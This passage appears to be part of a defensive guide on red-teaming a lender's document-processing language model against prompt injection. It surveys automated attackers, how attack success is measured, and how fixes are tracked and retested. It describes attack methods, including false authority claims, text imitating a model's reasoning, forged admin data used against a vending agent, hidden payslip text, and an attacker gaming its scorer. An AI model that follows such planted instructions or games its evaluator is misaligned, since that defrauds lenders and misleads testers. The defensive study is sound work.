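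Attackers also exploited the scoring. In one practice task for direct injection, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common. Nobody learns anything about security from them, and a lender running its own search should expect to find some among its "successes" when a person reads them.

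In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against only one defender, and it often kept repeating a narrow class of attacks. They then used many defenders, including models that were good at resisting different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weakness. In a separate test, they trained an early version against nine defenders that did not learn, then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target.

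Training the defenders at the same time keeps the attacker searching for new attacks. An approach works for a while, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dips until it finds another. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became better at beating the defender it trained against, worse against other models, and more likely to repeat itself. When they trained both, the attacker used simple attempts to override the defender's instructions early on, and later wrote text that imitated the defender's own reasoning, which exploits the same weakness that Ye and colleagues measured with their probes.

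All this took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use to prevent criminals from getting hold of it, which means the lender cannot use it.

### What GPT-Red found

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1, which some of the human participants had also attacked. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

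The gap is large, but people and GPT-Red did not make equal efforts. The competition's organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the last wave, so people had less time to study it than they had for most of the other models, while GPT-Red could query it repeatedly in every scenario. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better with access to the target, and GPT-Red did better still. So part of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test drafts quickly, and part from its training.

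The competition scenarios were simulations, but OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an Andon Labs agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chats with customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three. The attack included made-up data indicating that the message came from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

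This is one agent in one office, but it resembles the lender's situation more closely than a benchmark does. The attacker did not fully know how Vendy worked, and an attack developed on a copy still worked on the real system because the copy was a good one. If the lender's test system leaves out a filter or uses an older model, testers will find some attacks that fail in production and miss others that would have worked.

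The third test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to make it leak data in ten situations. They could choose which situation to attack next and apply what they had learned from the others. Over three runs each, both made similar progress on the easy situations, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The test was small, but it suggests that when a company uses an ordinary model as an attacker and the attacks stop succeeding, the model may have reached its own limit while the target still has many weaknesses.

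Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images and attacks that develop over several exchanges. It can produce images, and in one case it made a realistic coffee shop receipt containing a harmful web address. The lender receives receipts and similar documents all day, so the gap in image training matters here.

### Testing a model from the outside

Most companies rent their language model from a developer and reach it over the internet. They can't see its internal workings, often can't see its reasoning, and can't afford to train a GPT-Red. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an attacker for this situation that needs no training and no inside access. It sends text to the target and reads the tool calls, tool results and visible replies. The lender could supply all of these because it runs the software around the model, though not the model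 itself.

AutoPI works from a catalogue of 34 techniques for constructing an injection, such as claiming authority, imitating an error message or switching language, which are divided into 132 variants. In its main mode, AutoPI first tries a known fixed attack, if there is one. A language model then writes one short injection for each variant, fitted to the document that will contain it. When an injection fails, the same model acts as a judge and gives a reason, for instance that the target detected that the text was out of place. It then rewrites the injection up to three times without changing the technique. This takes at most 529 attempts per scenario.

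Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI this way because attackers that aim only for a high success rate tend to repeat themselves. They compared it with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work such as banking and email. These included Climbing the Hill, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets, and PIMiner, which Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agent Against Agent*. PIMiner keeps written notes on which strategies have worked and picks from them for each new case. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open-weight model.

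| Attacker | Prepared in advance | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost | Techniques among its successes, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 84% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking one known attack | No | 68% | 20 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57% | 22 |
| AutoPI, going through the catalogue | No | 43% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's catalogue search, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. If the lender used only that attacker and blocked false claims of authority, it might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind result that shows how a general attacker can miss weaknesses. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, text posing as a new turn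 in the conversation. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

The last column favours AutoPI, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. When they compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's catalogue search still led, but only by 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. They also measured variety without the catalogue, by how far apart the texts lay in a numerical representation of meaning. On that measure, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across the full set of scenarios, and AutoPI led only in the subset that the standard fixed attack had failed to break. AutoPI probably searches more widely than its rivals, but by a smaller margin than the table shows.

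Against a tougher model, all of these tools did only slightly better than a standard fixed attack. Damianakis and Psounis chose 97 AgentDojo scenarios and attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The fixed attack broke four scenarios on the first try. After about 44,500 runs of the agent, AutoPI's catalogue search had broken six. Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke five each. A difference of one scenario is too small to rank the attackers, and the strongest models were not tested because the cost would have exceeded the budget. If a lender runs such a search on a recent model and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the model resists attack, but a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

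PIMiner also suits companies with outside access, and it needs far fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues allow it ten tries per case after it has built up its notes. They say that querying the target models while building the notes costs about $20, plus a subscription to the attacking model. In a test on 21 of the Gray Swan scenarios, PIMiner attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully in 28.6% of them on the first try and 42.9% within ten tries.

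Wang and colleagues compare the first of these figures with the 1.0% of attempts in which human participants beat the same model. The comparison is biased in PIMiner's favour, because the human figure includes beginners' exploratory tries, while PIMiner had already practised on 20 other scenarios from the same competition, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its targets. Against GPT-5.1, which it had not practised on, PIMiner succeeded in 61.9% of the scenarios within ten tries. This result is better evidence that its notes carry over to other models.

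AutoPI would be a reasonable place for the lender to start. Someone would have to write a small program that inserts the text, runs the model once and reports whether the income field changed. AutoPI handles only text, so it could test five of the six entry points on the lender's map, but not the photograph. A single pass through the catalogue takes at most 133 attempts, so testing one scenario for each of the five would take no more than 665 runs of the model. That is few enough to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

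### What automated attackers leave to people

All these systems search for text to insert in a place someone has already chosen. Wallace and colleagues note that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not cover. OpenAI had earlier described human and automated red-teaming as complementary, with people contributing a variety of problems and attacks and software producing examples on a larger scale.

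Several attacks that outside researchers have found against real products support this. A program that only rewrites injected text would never find the forged click that Manifold Security used against Claude for Chrome. Rein's researchers moved from the retailer's chat box to its less strictly filtered search field, which an automated attacker assigned to the chat box would not have done.

The same applies to a second salary figure hidden in white text on a payslip. AutoPI's catalogue lists ways to construct an instruction, so AutoPI would not produce a bare number however long it ran. A loan officer who has handled forged payslips for ten years might think of it in a minute, and could then have a program try it with different fonts, positions and layouts.

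People also have to decide what counts as a success. In the competition, the organisers defined the harmful action for each scenario, and the checks detected only that action. If the lender sets its attacker the goal of getting the model to raise the income figure, the software will record a failure when the model leaves the figure unchanged but describes a temporary job as permanent in its summary. Someone who reads a sample of the failed runs could notice the error and add that kind of error as a new goal.

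## How resistance is measured and what the scores mean

The lender's score depends on what it counts as a successful attack, what it divides the number of successes by, and how hard it attacked. Between July and September 2026, developers published attack success rates from 0.05% to 91% for leading models. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

### Three ways to count successes

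Suppose the lender tests one scenario for each of the five text entry points on its map and makes 20 attempts per scenario. Nine attempts succeed through the payslip and one through the company register's answer. Every attempt in the other three scenarios fails.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate per attempt | 10 successes in 100 attempts | 10% |
| Attack success rate per scenario | At least one success in 2 of 5 scenarios | 40% |
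| Success within five attempts | Chance that five tries include a success, averaged over the five scenarios | 24% |

If someone picks five of the 20 payslip attempts at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them succeeded. The chance is 25% for the register and zero for the other three scenarios, so the average in the last row is 24%.

The lender could truthfully call any of these numbers its attack success rate. The per-scenario figure also means little unless the lender says how many attempts it made, since another 100 attempts might succeed in a third scenario.

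Published tests can show much wider gaps between the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports pre-release tests in 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario and succeeded once in each of two scenarios, or in 0.07% of attempts but 14% of scenarios.

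The right measure depends on the attacker. Most applicants who hide text in a payslip will probably try once, so the per-attempt success rate is the right measure for them. If the lender receives 50,000 applications a year, and hidden instructions are as common as in the CVs that Zhang and colleagues examined (about one in 1,400), it will face about 36 attempts a year. At a 10% success rate, three or four would succeed. A fraud ring that applies under many names can try many times, so the chance of success within k attempts is more relevant. The engineers also need a separate result for each scenario, because they can't otherwise see that they should start with the payslip.

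### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 show how much this can differ from what happens. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition with 272,000 attempts, tested the model on attacks from a different contest. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked especially well across several models. The third column below shows the success rates from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

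| Tries | Formula with p = 4.7% | Observed | Formula if 37% of scenarios never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The formula does reasonably well at ten tries but badly at a hundred, because it assumes that every scenario is equally easy to break, when some are much weaker than others. The last column assumes instead that attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and work on 7.5% of tries in the rest. That split is a guess chosen to fit the results, and real scenarios surely vary more gradually, but it comes close to all three observed figures.

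When some scenarios are easier to break than others, the success rate over multiple attempts is always lower than the simple formula predicts, as long as the attempts within each scenario are independent. This is because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios that the attacker has already broken or can't break at all. An attacker who learns from failures could raise the rate, but in one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 it still fell short of the formula's prediction. The attacker revised its injections over 200 attempts against the model as a coding agent. It succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, whereas the formula predicts 45%.

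So the lender has to run a hundred tries to measure its risk from a hundred tries, rather than extrapolate from the success rate for one. It should also check each attack's success rate, because a 10% overall rate could include a payslip attack that works almost half the time, as in the invented results above. An applicant who discovers that attack can repeat it or sell it.

### What zero successes can prove

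Anthropic reported a browser test in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each, and no attack succeeded when the company's strongest product safeguards were on. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on this result.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence that successes are rare, but it can't show that there are none. Suppose attacks can succeed in a share q of all comparable scenarios. The chance that a random sample of 129 contains no such scenario is (1 − q)^129. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%, so 2.3% is the upper limit at the usual 95% level of confidence. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this limit.

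The calculation requires a random sample, but Anthropic chose the scenarios itself, partly to make sure that the model would always see the attack. Nobody can draw a random sample of the web pages that attackers will write next year, so the 2.3% is best read as the minimum uncertainty that remains after such a test. Dividing three by all 1,290 attempts would also be wrong, because we learn a lot about one page from ten failed attempts on it, but little about other kinds of page.

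Other results with the same safeguards suggest that the true rate isn't quite zero. Attacks succeeded in one scenario against the older Claude Opus 4.8. The later test for Fable 5.1 used 110 scenarios, and attacks succeeded in none of them against Fable 5.1 but in one against its predecessor, Fable 5.

If the lender tests five scenarios and every attack fails, the upper limit is 45%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 scenarios with no successful attacks. Few companies will write 300 by hand, but a program could generate many of them by varying the document type, the layout and the attacker's goal.

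### The latest scores

Developers test their models in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies disclose different things. For example, Anthropic gave results from its own browser test and Gray Swan's tests, while OpenAI used an internal test of attacks through connected apps.

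Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark is the best common measure, because it applies the same attacks to models from several companies. It grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. The attacker's aims include stealing data, destroying it and making payments.

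| Model | Success within 1 try | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 tries. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published these numbers and its own models scored best, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The comparison may slightly favour the competitors, because the Claude models ran without Anthropic's specific protections against injection, while the other models ran through their public services, which may include such protections.

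Fable 5.1's score is an average over very different kinds of work. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The attackers' 0.1% success rate at one try comes from only five successful runs out of 7,124, so two or three more would have changed it noticeably.

The 0.0% is relevant to the lender because its language model uses tools and doesn't operate a screen, but the score is only partly reassuring. The benchmark's scenarios involve drastic actions such as sending money to a stranger. They don't cover much less conspicuous actions, such as copying 5,100 into a form instead of 2,100.

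All these figures describe models that already have successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the company's current top model, which has its own system card, and compares it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on other abilities. A lender choosing a supplier should look up the score for the exact model it would use.

### How the same model gets different scores

Opus 5 has different scores on the Gray Swan benchmark in two of Anthropic's cards. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries in 2.0% of cases in the model's own card and in 4.8% of cases in the September card. Between the two tests, the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% in the September card, which made it almost five times as robust as Opus 5 on the same attacks. Comparing that 1.0% with the 2.0% from the earlier card would make Fable 5.1 seem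 only twice as robust.

The larger attack set probably explains most of the increase, but Anthropic had also changed which model answered some requests. In the September test, separate programs called classifiers checked for requests related to hacking or biology. When one of them flagged a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answered instead of the newer one. Anthropic handles its customers' requests the same way, so the change made the test more realistic, but the score now measures a mixture of models.

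This mixing seems to have had a large effect in a separate test on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in the first card and 2.68% in the second. In the second test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in place of Opus 5. Shade's success rate against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model that never handed over a request, was 0.3% both times, which suggests that the substitutions caused most of the increase for Opus 5.

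Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on the same 40 scenarios. The models reasoned before acting and ran without protections against injection.

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |

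A stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Fable 5.1 had done worse than Opus 5 against the original attacker but did better against the stronger one.

Substitutions complicate Fable 5.1's results as well. Every successful attack on it happened while Opus 4.8 was answering, and the stronger attacker failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier sends requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8. Some of the most effective attacks may therefore never have reached Fable 5.1.

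### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of attacks on every model. It is easy to run and repeat, and it allows fair comparisons if no model has trained on the list. A model trained to recognise every attack on the list may still fail against a new one. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target and its defences. Anthropic warns in all three of its cards that good results on a fixed list can create a false sense of security, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences.

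Fixed tests also stop being informative once every model passes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, reports a perfect score of 1.000 for GPT-5.6 Sol on known attacks through connected apps. Three earlier OpenAI models had scored 0.998 or higher, so the test no longer separates the models. OpenAI ran it at the model's lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. Anthropic likewise dropped the benchmark it had used for Opus 4.5 because several of its models scored at or near the maximum.

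In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared the two approaches on the same model, using 80 pairs of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. One method, GCG, uses a model's internal calculations to choose small changes to the text. It needs full access to the model, so they developed these attacks on small open-weight models and then tried them unchanged on OpenAI's GPT-5, but the attacks didn't transfer.

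Their other method, TAP, is an automated attacker that needs no access to the model's internals and keeps refining its best-scoring attempts. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, about 5% of attacks succeeded, and the success rate within four attempts was 30%. A company that had used only the borrowed attacks would have thought GPT-5 was safe.

Hofer and colleagues must have calculated those last two rates over different runs or in different ways. If a single try succeeds 5% of the time on average, four tries can succeed at least once in no more than 20% of cases, and they reach 20% only if no case has more than one success. Readers can check any published score this way, by multiplying the single-try rate by the number of tries to get the upper limit.

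Hofer and colleagues also found that more capable attacking models wrote better injections, but some models with strong safety training refused to write any. If a tester's software counts these refusals as failed attacks, the target will look more robust than it is.

Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it on the new ones without further training. For the September browser test, Anthropic generated the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on its newer models. The newer models had an advantage in both tests because nobody had developed the attacks against them.

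A strong adaptive test can also exaggerate the danger. The stronger version of Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios Gray Swan used to test it, and got 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. The lender would notice an applicant who uploaded 200 versions of a payslip. The 91% for Opus 5 therefore measures how the model holds up against a very well-prepared attacker, and isn't a forecast of how it would perform at the lender.

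### Two pictures of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI and Anthropic have published results that appear to conflict for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that the model fails on 0.05% of the direct injections written by GPT-Red. Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 card that attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries in 20.0% of cases on the Gray Swan benchmark, a rate 400 times as high.

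Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts. OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, and Anthropic's single-attempt figure is 3.1%.

The type of attack accounts for much of the remaining difference. OpenAI's 0.05% is for direct injections, whereas the Gray Swan benchmark tests indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own tests found higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. On several of OpenAI's indirect benchmarks, which cover developer tools and web browsing, the model resisted more than 97% of attacks, leaving a failure rate of up to 3%, close to the 3.1% in Anthropic's card. The tests differ, so the match is partly luck, but the two companies' results no longer look contradictory.

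Training may explain some of the remaining difference. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker it later used to test the model. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training, but an attacker can use similar methods in different scenarios. The Gray Swan attacks came from human competitors, and Gray Swan selected them for working on many models. GPT-5.6 Sol also does less well against some types of direct injection than the 0.05% suggests. For attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, Wallace and colleagues report only that the success rate is now below 10%, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1.

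Anthropic's figures are the more useful of the two for the lender, because the attackers in Anthropic's tests hide their text in documents. The lender would still have to decide whether the figure for one attempt or the figure for 15 better matches what its applicants will do.

### When the judge is wrong

Testers need a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. AgentDojo uses ordinary code that inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes after each run to see whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Code like this makes few mistakes about what it checks, but it can't judge whether a summary is misleading, so testers often use another language model for that.

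A judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. In its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and found that it caught nearly every successful attack but also reported some successes that hadn't happened. Anthropic therefore considered the score conservative, since the attacks' true success rate was probably lower.

False reports of success distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. If ten of 10,000 attempts succeed, the true rate is 0.1%. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of the failed attempts as successes adds about 100 false ones, which raises the measured rate to 1.1%. The effect on per-scenario scores is even larger. The attacker in Anthropic's test had 100 attempts on each web page. With the same 1% error rate, and independent errors, the judge would report at least one success on about 63% of the pages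 where every attack had failed.

An automated attacker can make this worse by exploiting the judge's errors. One of OpenAI's attackers did this when it asked for a reply in Chinese. Hofer and colleagues avoided the problem by using a model's scores to guide the search and counting the final successes with AgentDojo's code.

The lender can copy this division of work. It made the test payslips, so it knows the true income on each one, and a one-line program can compare that figure with the one in the form. It needs a model to judge the summaries, and a loan officer should read every successful attack the model reports before anyone adds it to the total. There should be few enough for the officer to read them all.

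Testers can also run the wrong test without noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the Claude models reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. In the screen-based test, the reported success rate of attacks against Opus 5 without reasoning was 0.39% in the first card and 3.57% after the correction. The second test also substituted older models, which may have contributed to the increase.

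The choice of which runs to include can change a score. A model that stops a task before opening the page with the injection hasn't resisted anything. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 browser test counted only the attacks that the model encountered, and in later versions the company selected scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack.

### Finished tasks and false alarms

A low attack success rate means little if the model achieves it by refusing ordinary work. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and lost ability, and report that its ordinary abilities were unaffected. Hofer and colleagues also published how often each model completed its tasks when not under attack.

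The lender should therefore run its ordinary cases alongside the attacks and report how many the model completes correctly. Some of these cases should include harmless instructions, since real documents often contain them. A bank statement may tell the reader to call a number about an error, and an employer's letter may ask for a reply by Friday. A model that treats every such sentence as an attack will fail honest applicants. The lender should also check that the model finishes its work when an attack is present. If the model ignores the hidden text but leaves the income field blank, that is better than entering a false figure, but somebody still has to process the application.

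Detectors need a separate count of false alarms. Suppose the lender adds a detector that catches all 36 attempts it expects each year but also flags 1% of honest applications. With 50,000 applications, that makes about 500 false alarms, so 93% of flagged applicants have done nothing wrong. If a loan officer needs ten minutes to open each original document, the false alarms will take about 83 hours a year, which a lender of this size can manage. At a false alarm rate of 10%, they would take over 800 hours, and the officers would probably start clearing alerts without looking. If the lender instead refused every flagged application automatically, it would turn away about 500 honest people a year even at the 1% rate, to stop 36 attempts, most of which would have failed anyway.

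## From a finding to a fix, and testing again

Suppose a tester at the lender hides a line of text in a payslip, and the language model enters a monthly income of 5,100 instead of 2,100. The finding is of little use to the lender until somebody changes the system to stop the attack, and somebody else checks months later that the attack still fails. Google has published a detailed account of how it does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace products. The lender can follow the same steps on a smaller scale.

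### One catalogue for every finding

Gavish describes a single catalogue that holds every attack Google learns of, from inside or outside the company. Some come from live hacking events, where Google lets invited researchers attack features before release. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether the catalogue already contains it, label its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

At the lender, the tester first uploads the same payslip 20 times, because a language model can respond differently to the same document. The wrong income appears nine times. The tester saves the payslip, the completed forms, and the model's version, instructions and settings. If the attack stops working a month later, a colleague can use these records to find out what changed.

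Next, the tester looks for duplicates. Another payslip in the catalogue may differ in wording and font but present the false figure in the same way, as a correction from the employer. A sensible rule is to treat two findings as duplicates if one fix would stop both. The lender should still keep the second payslip, because it can help test that fix.

Severity depends on the possible harm, how often the attack works, what the attacker needs, and whether anyone would notice. The payslip attack is serious on all four counts. It could cost the lender a whole loan, it works almost half the time, any applicant can upload a file, and a loan officer who reads only the summary will see nothing wrong. An attack that makes the summary rude might be less urgent even if it worked every time.

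The owner should be a named person who can change the faulty part, in this case the engineer in charge of document processing. The supplier is a poor choice even if the weakness lies in the model, because the lender can't control when the supplier will act. The lender should still tell the supplier before publishing anything, which not everyone does. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026), a co-author of a paper from the security company Dreadnode says he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing harmful outputs from its Llama Scout model.

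### Turning one attack into many

Blocking the exact sentence on the payslip would be quick, but the next applicant would word it differently. Google therefore uses a tool, Simula, to generate variants of each attack in its catalogue. Gavish reports that the new workflow generates 75% more of this synthetic data, though that figure measures Google's output, not its security.

Google trains its detectors on some of the variants and checks them on the rest. If the lender does the same, it would be better to hold back whole groups, such as every variant on a bank statement or every variant in French, than to split the variants at random. If a program writes 500 rewordings of one payslip, a random split will put near copies in both halves, and a detector could pass the check by memorising phrases.

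### Quick fixes and slow ones

Google can respond fastest with fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up web addresses, or restricting which tools the assistant can use in sequence. Engineers can change these rules in one central system without any retraining. They can also immediately block a particular pattern of text, which stops a known attack but few others.

Retraining detectors on the new variants takes longer. Some of Google's defences are themselves language models. Engineers rewrite the instructions for these and measure whether the new versions work better. Google also trains Gemini to ignore commands in the material it reads, which can help in every product that uses the model. According to Gavish, this training has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but the post gives no figures.

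The lender can't retrain a model it rents, but on the first day it could send a loan officer every payslip that contains invisible text. Over the next few weeks, it could build a detector that compares the text in the file with a picture of the page. The engineer should set a date for reviewing the first rule, because temporary rules tend to stay in place after people forget the reason for them.

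OpenAI has a similar process for its Atlas browser. It trains updated models against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. It also studies the records of those attacks for ways to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate them in the same process and then change defences across its products.

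A lender can also learn from real attacks. If a loan officer finds hidden text in a real application, the testers can copy the technique into an invented payslip and add it to the catalogue. They shouldn't keep the applicant's details in the catalogue.

### Checking that the fix works

The lender can copy Google's comparison of attacks with and without a defence, using the same test material each time. Its results might look like this, with invented numbers:

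| Test | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 200 held-back attack variants: wrong income entered | 84 | 3 |
| 500 honest payslips: correct income entered without delay | 488 | 479 |

The fix stops most of the variants but delays nine more honest applicants. That is probably a good trade if a loan officer can look at their payslips the same day. The three remaining attacks go back into the catalogue as new findings, since they may use a technique that the fix doesn't cover.

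A defence can greatly lower the success rate of attacks and still leave many weaknesses in place. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming tool, for three published defences. PI-Guard, which lowered the success rate most, removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. After a fix, the lender should therefore list the techniques that still succeed as well as count the successful attacks.

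Once the fix is live, the original payslip and the held-back variants become permanent tests, each stored with its true income of 2,100. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends keeping a versioned library of test scenarios, in which each entry describes the scenario, how the system should detect it, and what counts as success. When a permanent test fails, the engineer knows which old weakness has returned, but passing every test doesn't show how the system would handle attacks the lender hasn't seen.

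### When to test again

The lender should test again after any change that could affect how the model responds to a document. Model updates are the clearest case, and even an update meant to improve security can create a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in. If the lender's software pastes the payslip into the user's message instead of passing it as a tool result, such an update could make its system less safe while the supplier's scores for tool results improve.

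The lender should also test again when somebody changes a setting. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%. An engineer who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore make such attacks more likely to succeed. The lender shouldn't expect the same numbers, because the attacks in the study came from the user rather than from documents.

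Changes to the model's standing instructions can also undo a fix. An instruction to accept corrections from employers might help honest applicants but also make the model more likely to follow the hidden line on the payslip. The lender also needs to run new tests when it adds a tool or a source of documents, and when a new attack is published, even if nothing at the lender has changed.

Cisco's researchers recommend holding back a model for review if the success rate of the most effective attacks rises by more than three percentage points. That threshold suits a developer with thousands of tests. The lender would need roughly 1,800 runs of each version to reliably distinguish an increase from 10% to 13% from chance. It would do better to investigate any permanent test that used to pass and now fails repeatedly.

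Testing after each change isn't enough, because a supplier may adjust a hosted model or its filters without telling the lender, and attackers change their methods even when the system stays the same. AWS recommends automated tests on every release and on a schedule, along with regular exercises by human testers, and says the frequency should match the risk.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes running adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Testing old versions helps to explain why a new attack succeeds. If the attack also works on last year's model, the weakness is probably old and the testers have only just found it. If it works only on the new model, the update may have caused the weakness.

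### Testing a live service safely

Most tests should run on a copy of the system that has no connection to real customers or money. But a copy can differ from the live service, so the lender also needs to run a few tests on the live service itself.

For these, the testers should use separate accounts that can open only the records of invented customers. They can then simulate the theft of one of these records. If the model emails it to an address the testers control, they have shown, without exposing anyone's data, that the attack works. A simulated payment service should record each attempted transfer without moving any money, and the lender should block payouts on all test applications. For credit checks, the testers need the bureau's test service, since a search under an invented name could match a real person.

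If the language model keeps notes between cases, a false rule that a tester plants could affect the next real applicant, so test accounts need separate memory. The lender should also keep test applications out of the data it uses to train the default-risk model.

Before starting, the testers should write down what would make them stop. They should stop if a test opens a real customer's record, sends a message to an address outside an approved list, or slows the service for customers. Somebody with the power to cut off the test accounts' access must be on call. Telling the model to stop isn't a reliable substitute, because a hijacked model may ignore the instruction.

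Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes similar precautions in a laboratory study. The experiment attacked no live systems, limited outgoing connections to an approved list, and fixed some of its stopping rules in advance. It also had a switch that stopped the programs at their next checkpoint. That delay is fine in a laboratory, but on a live service the switch should stop them immediately.

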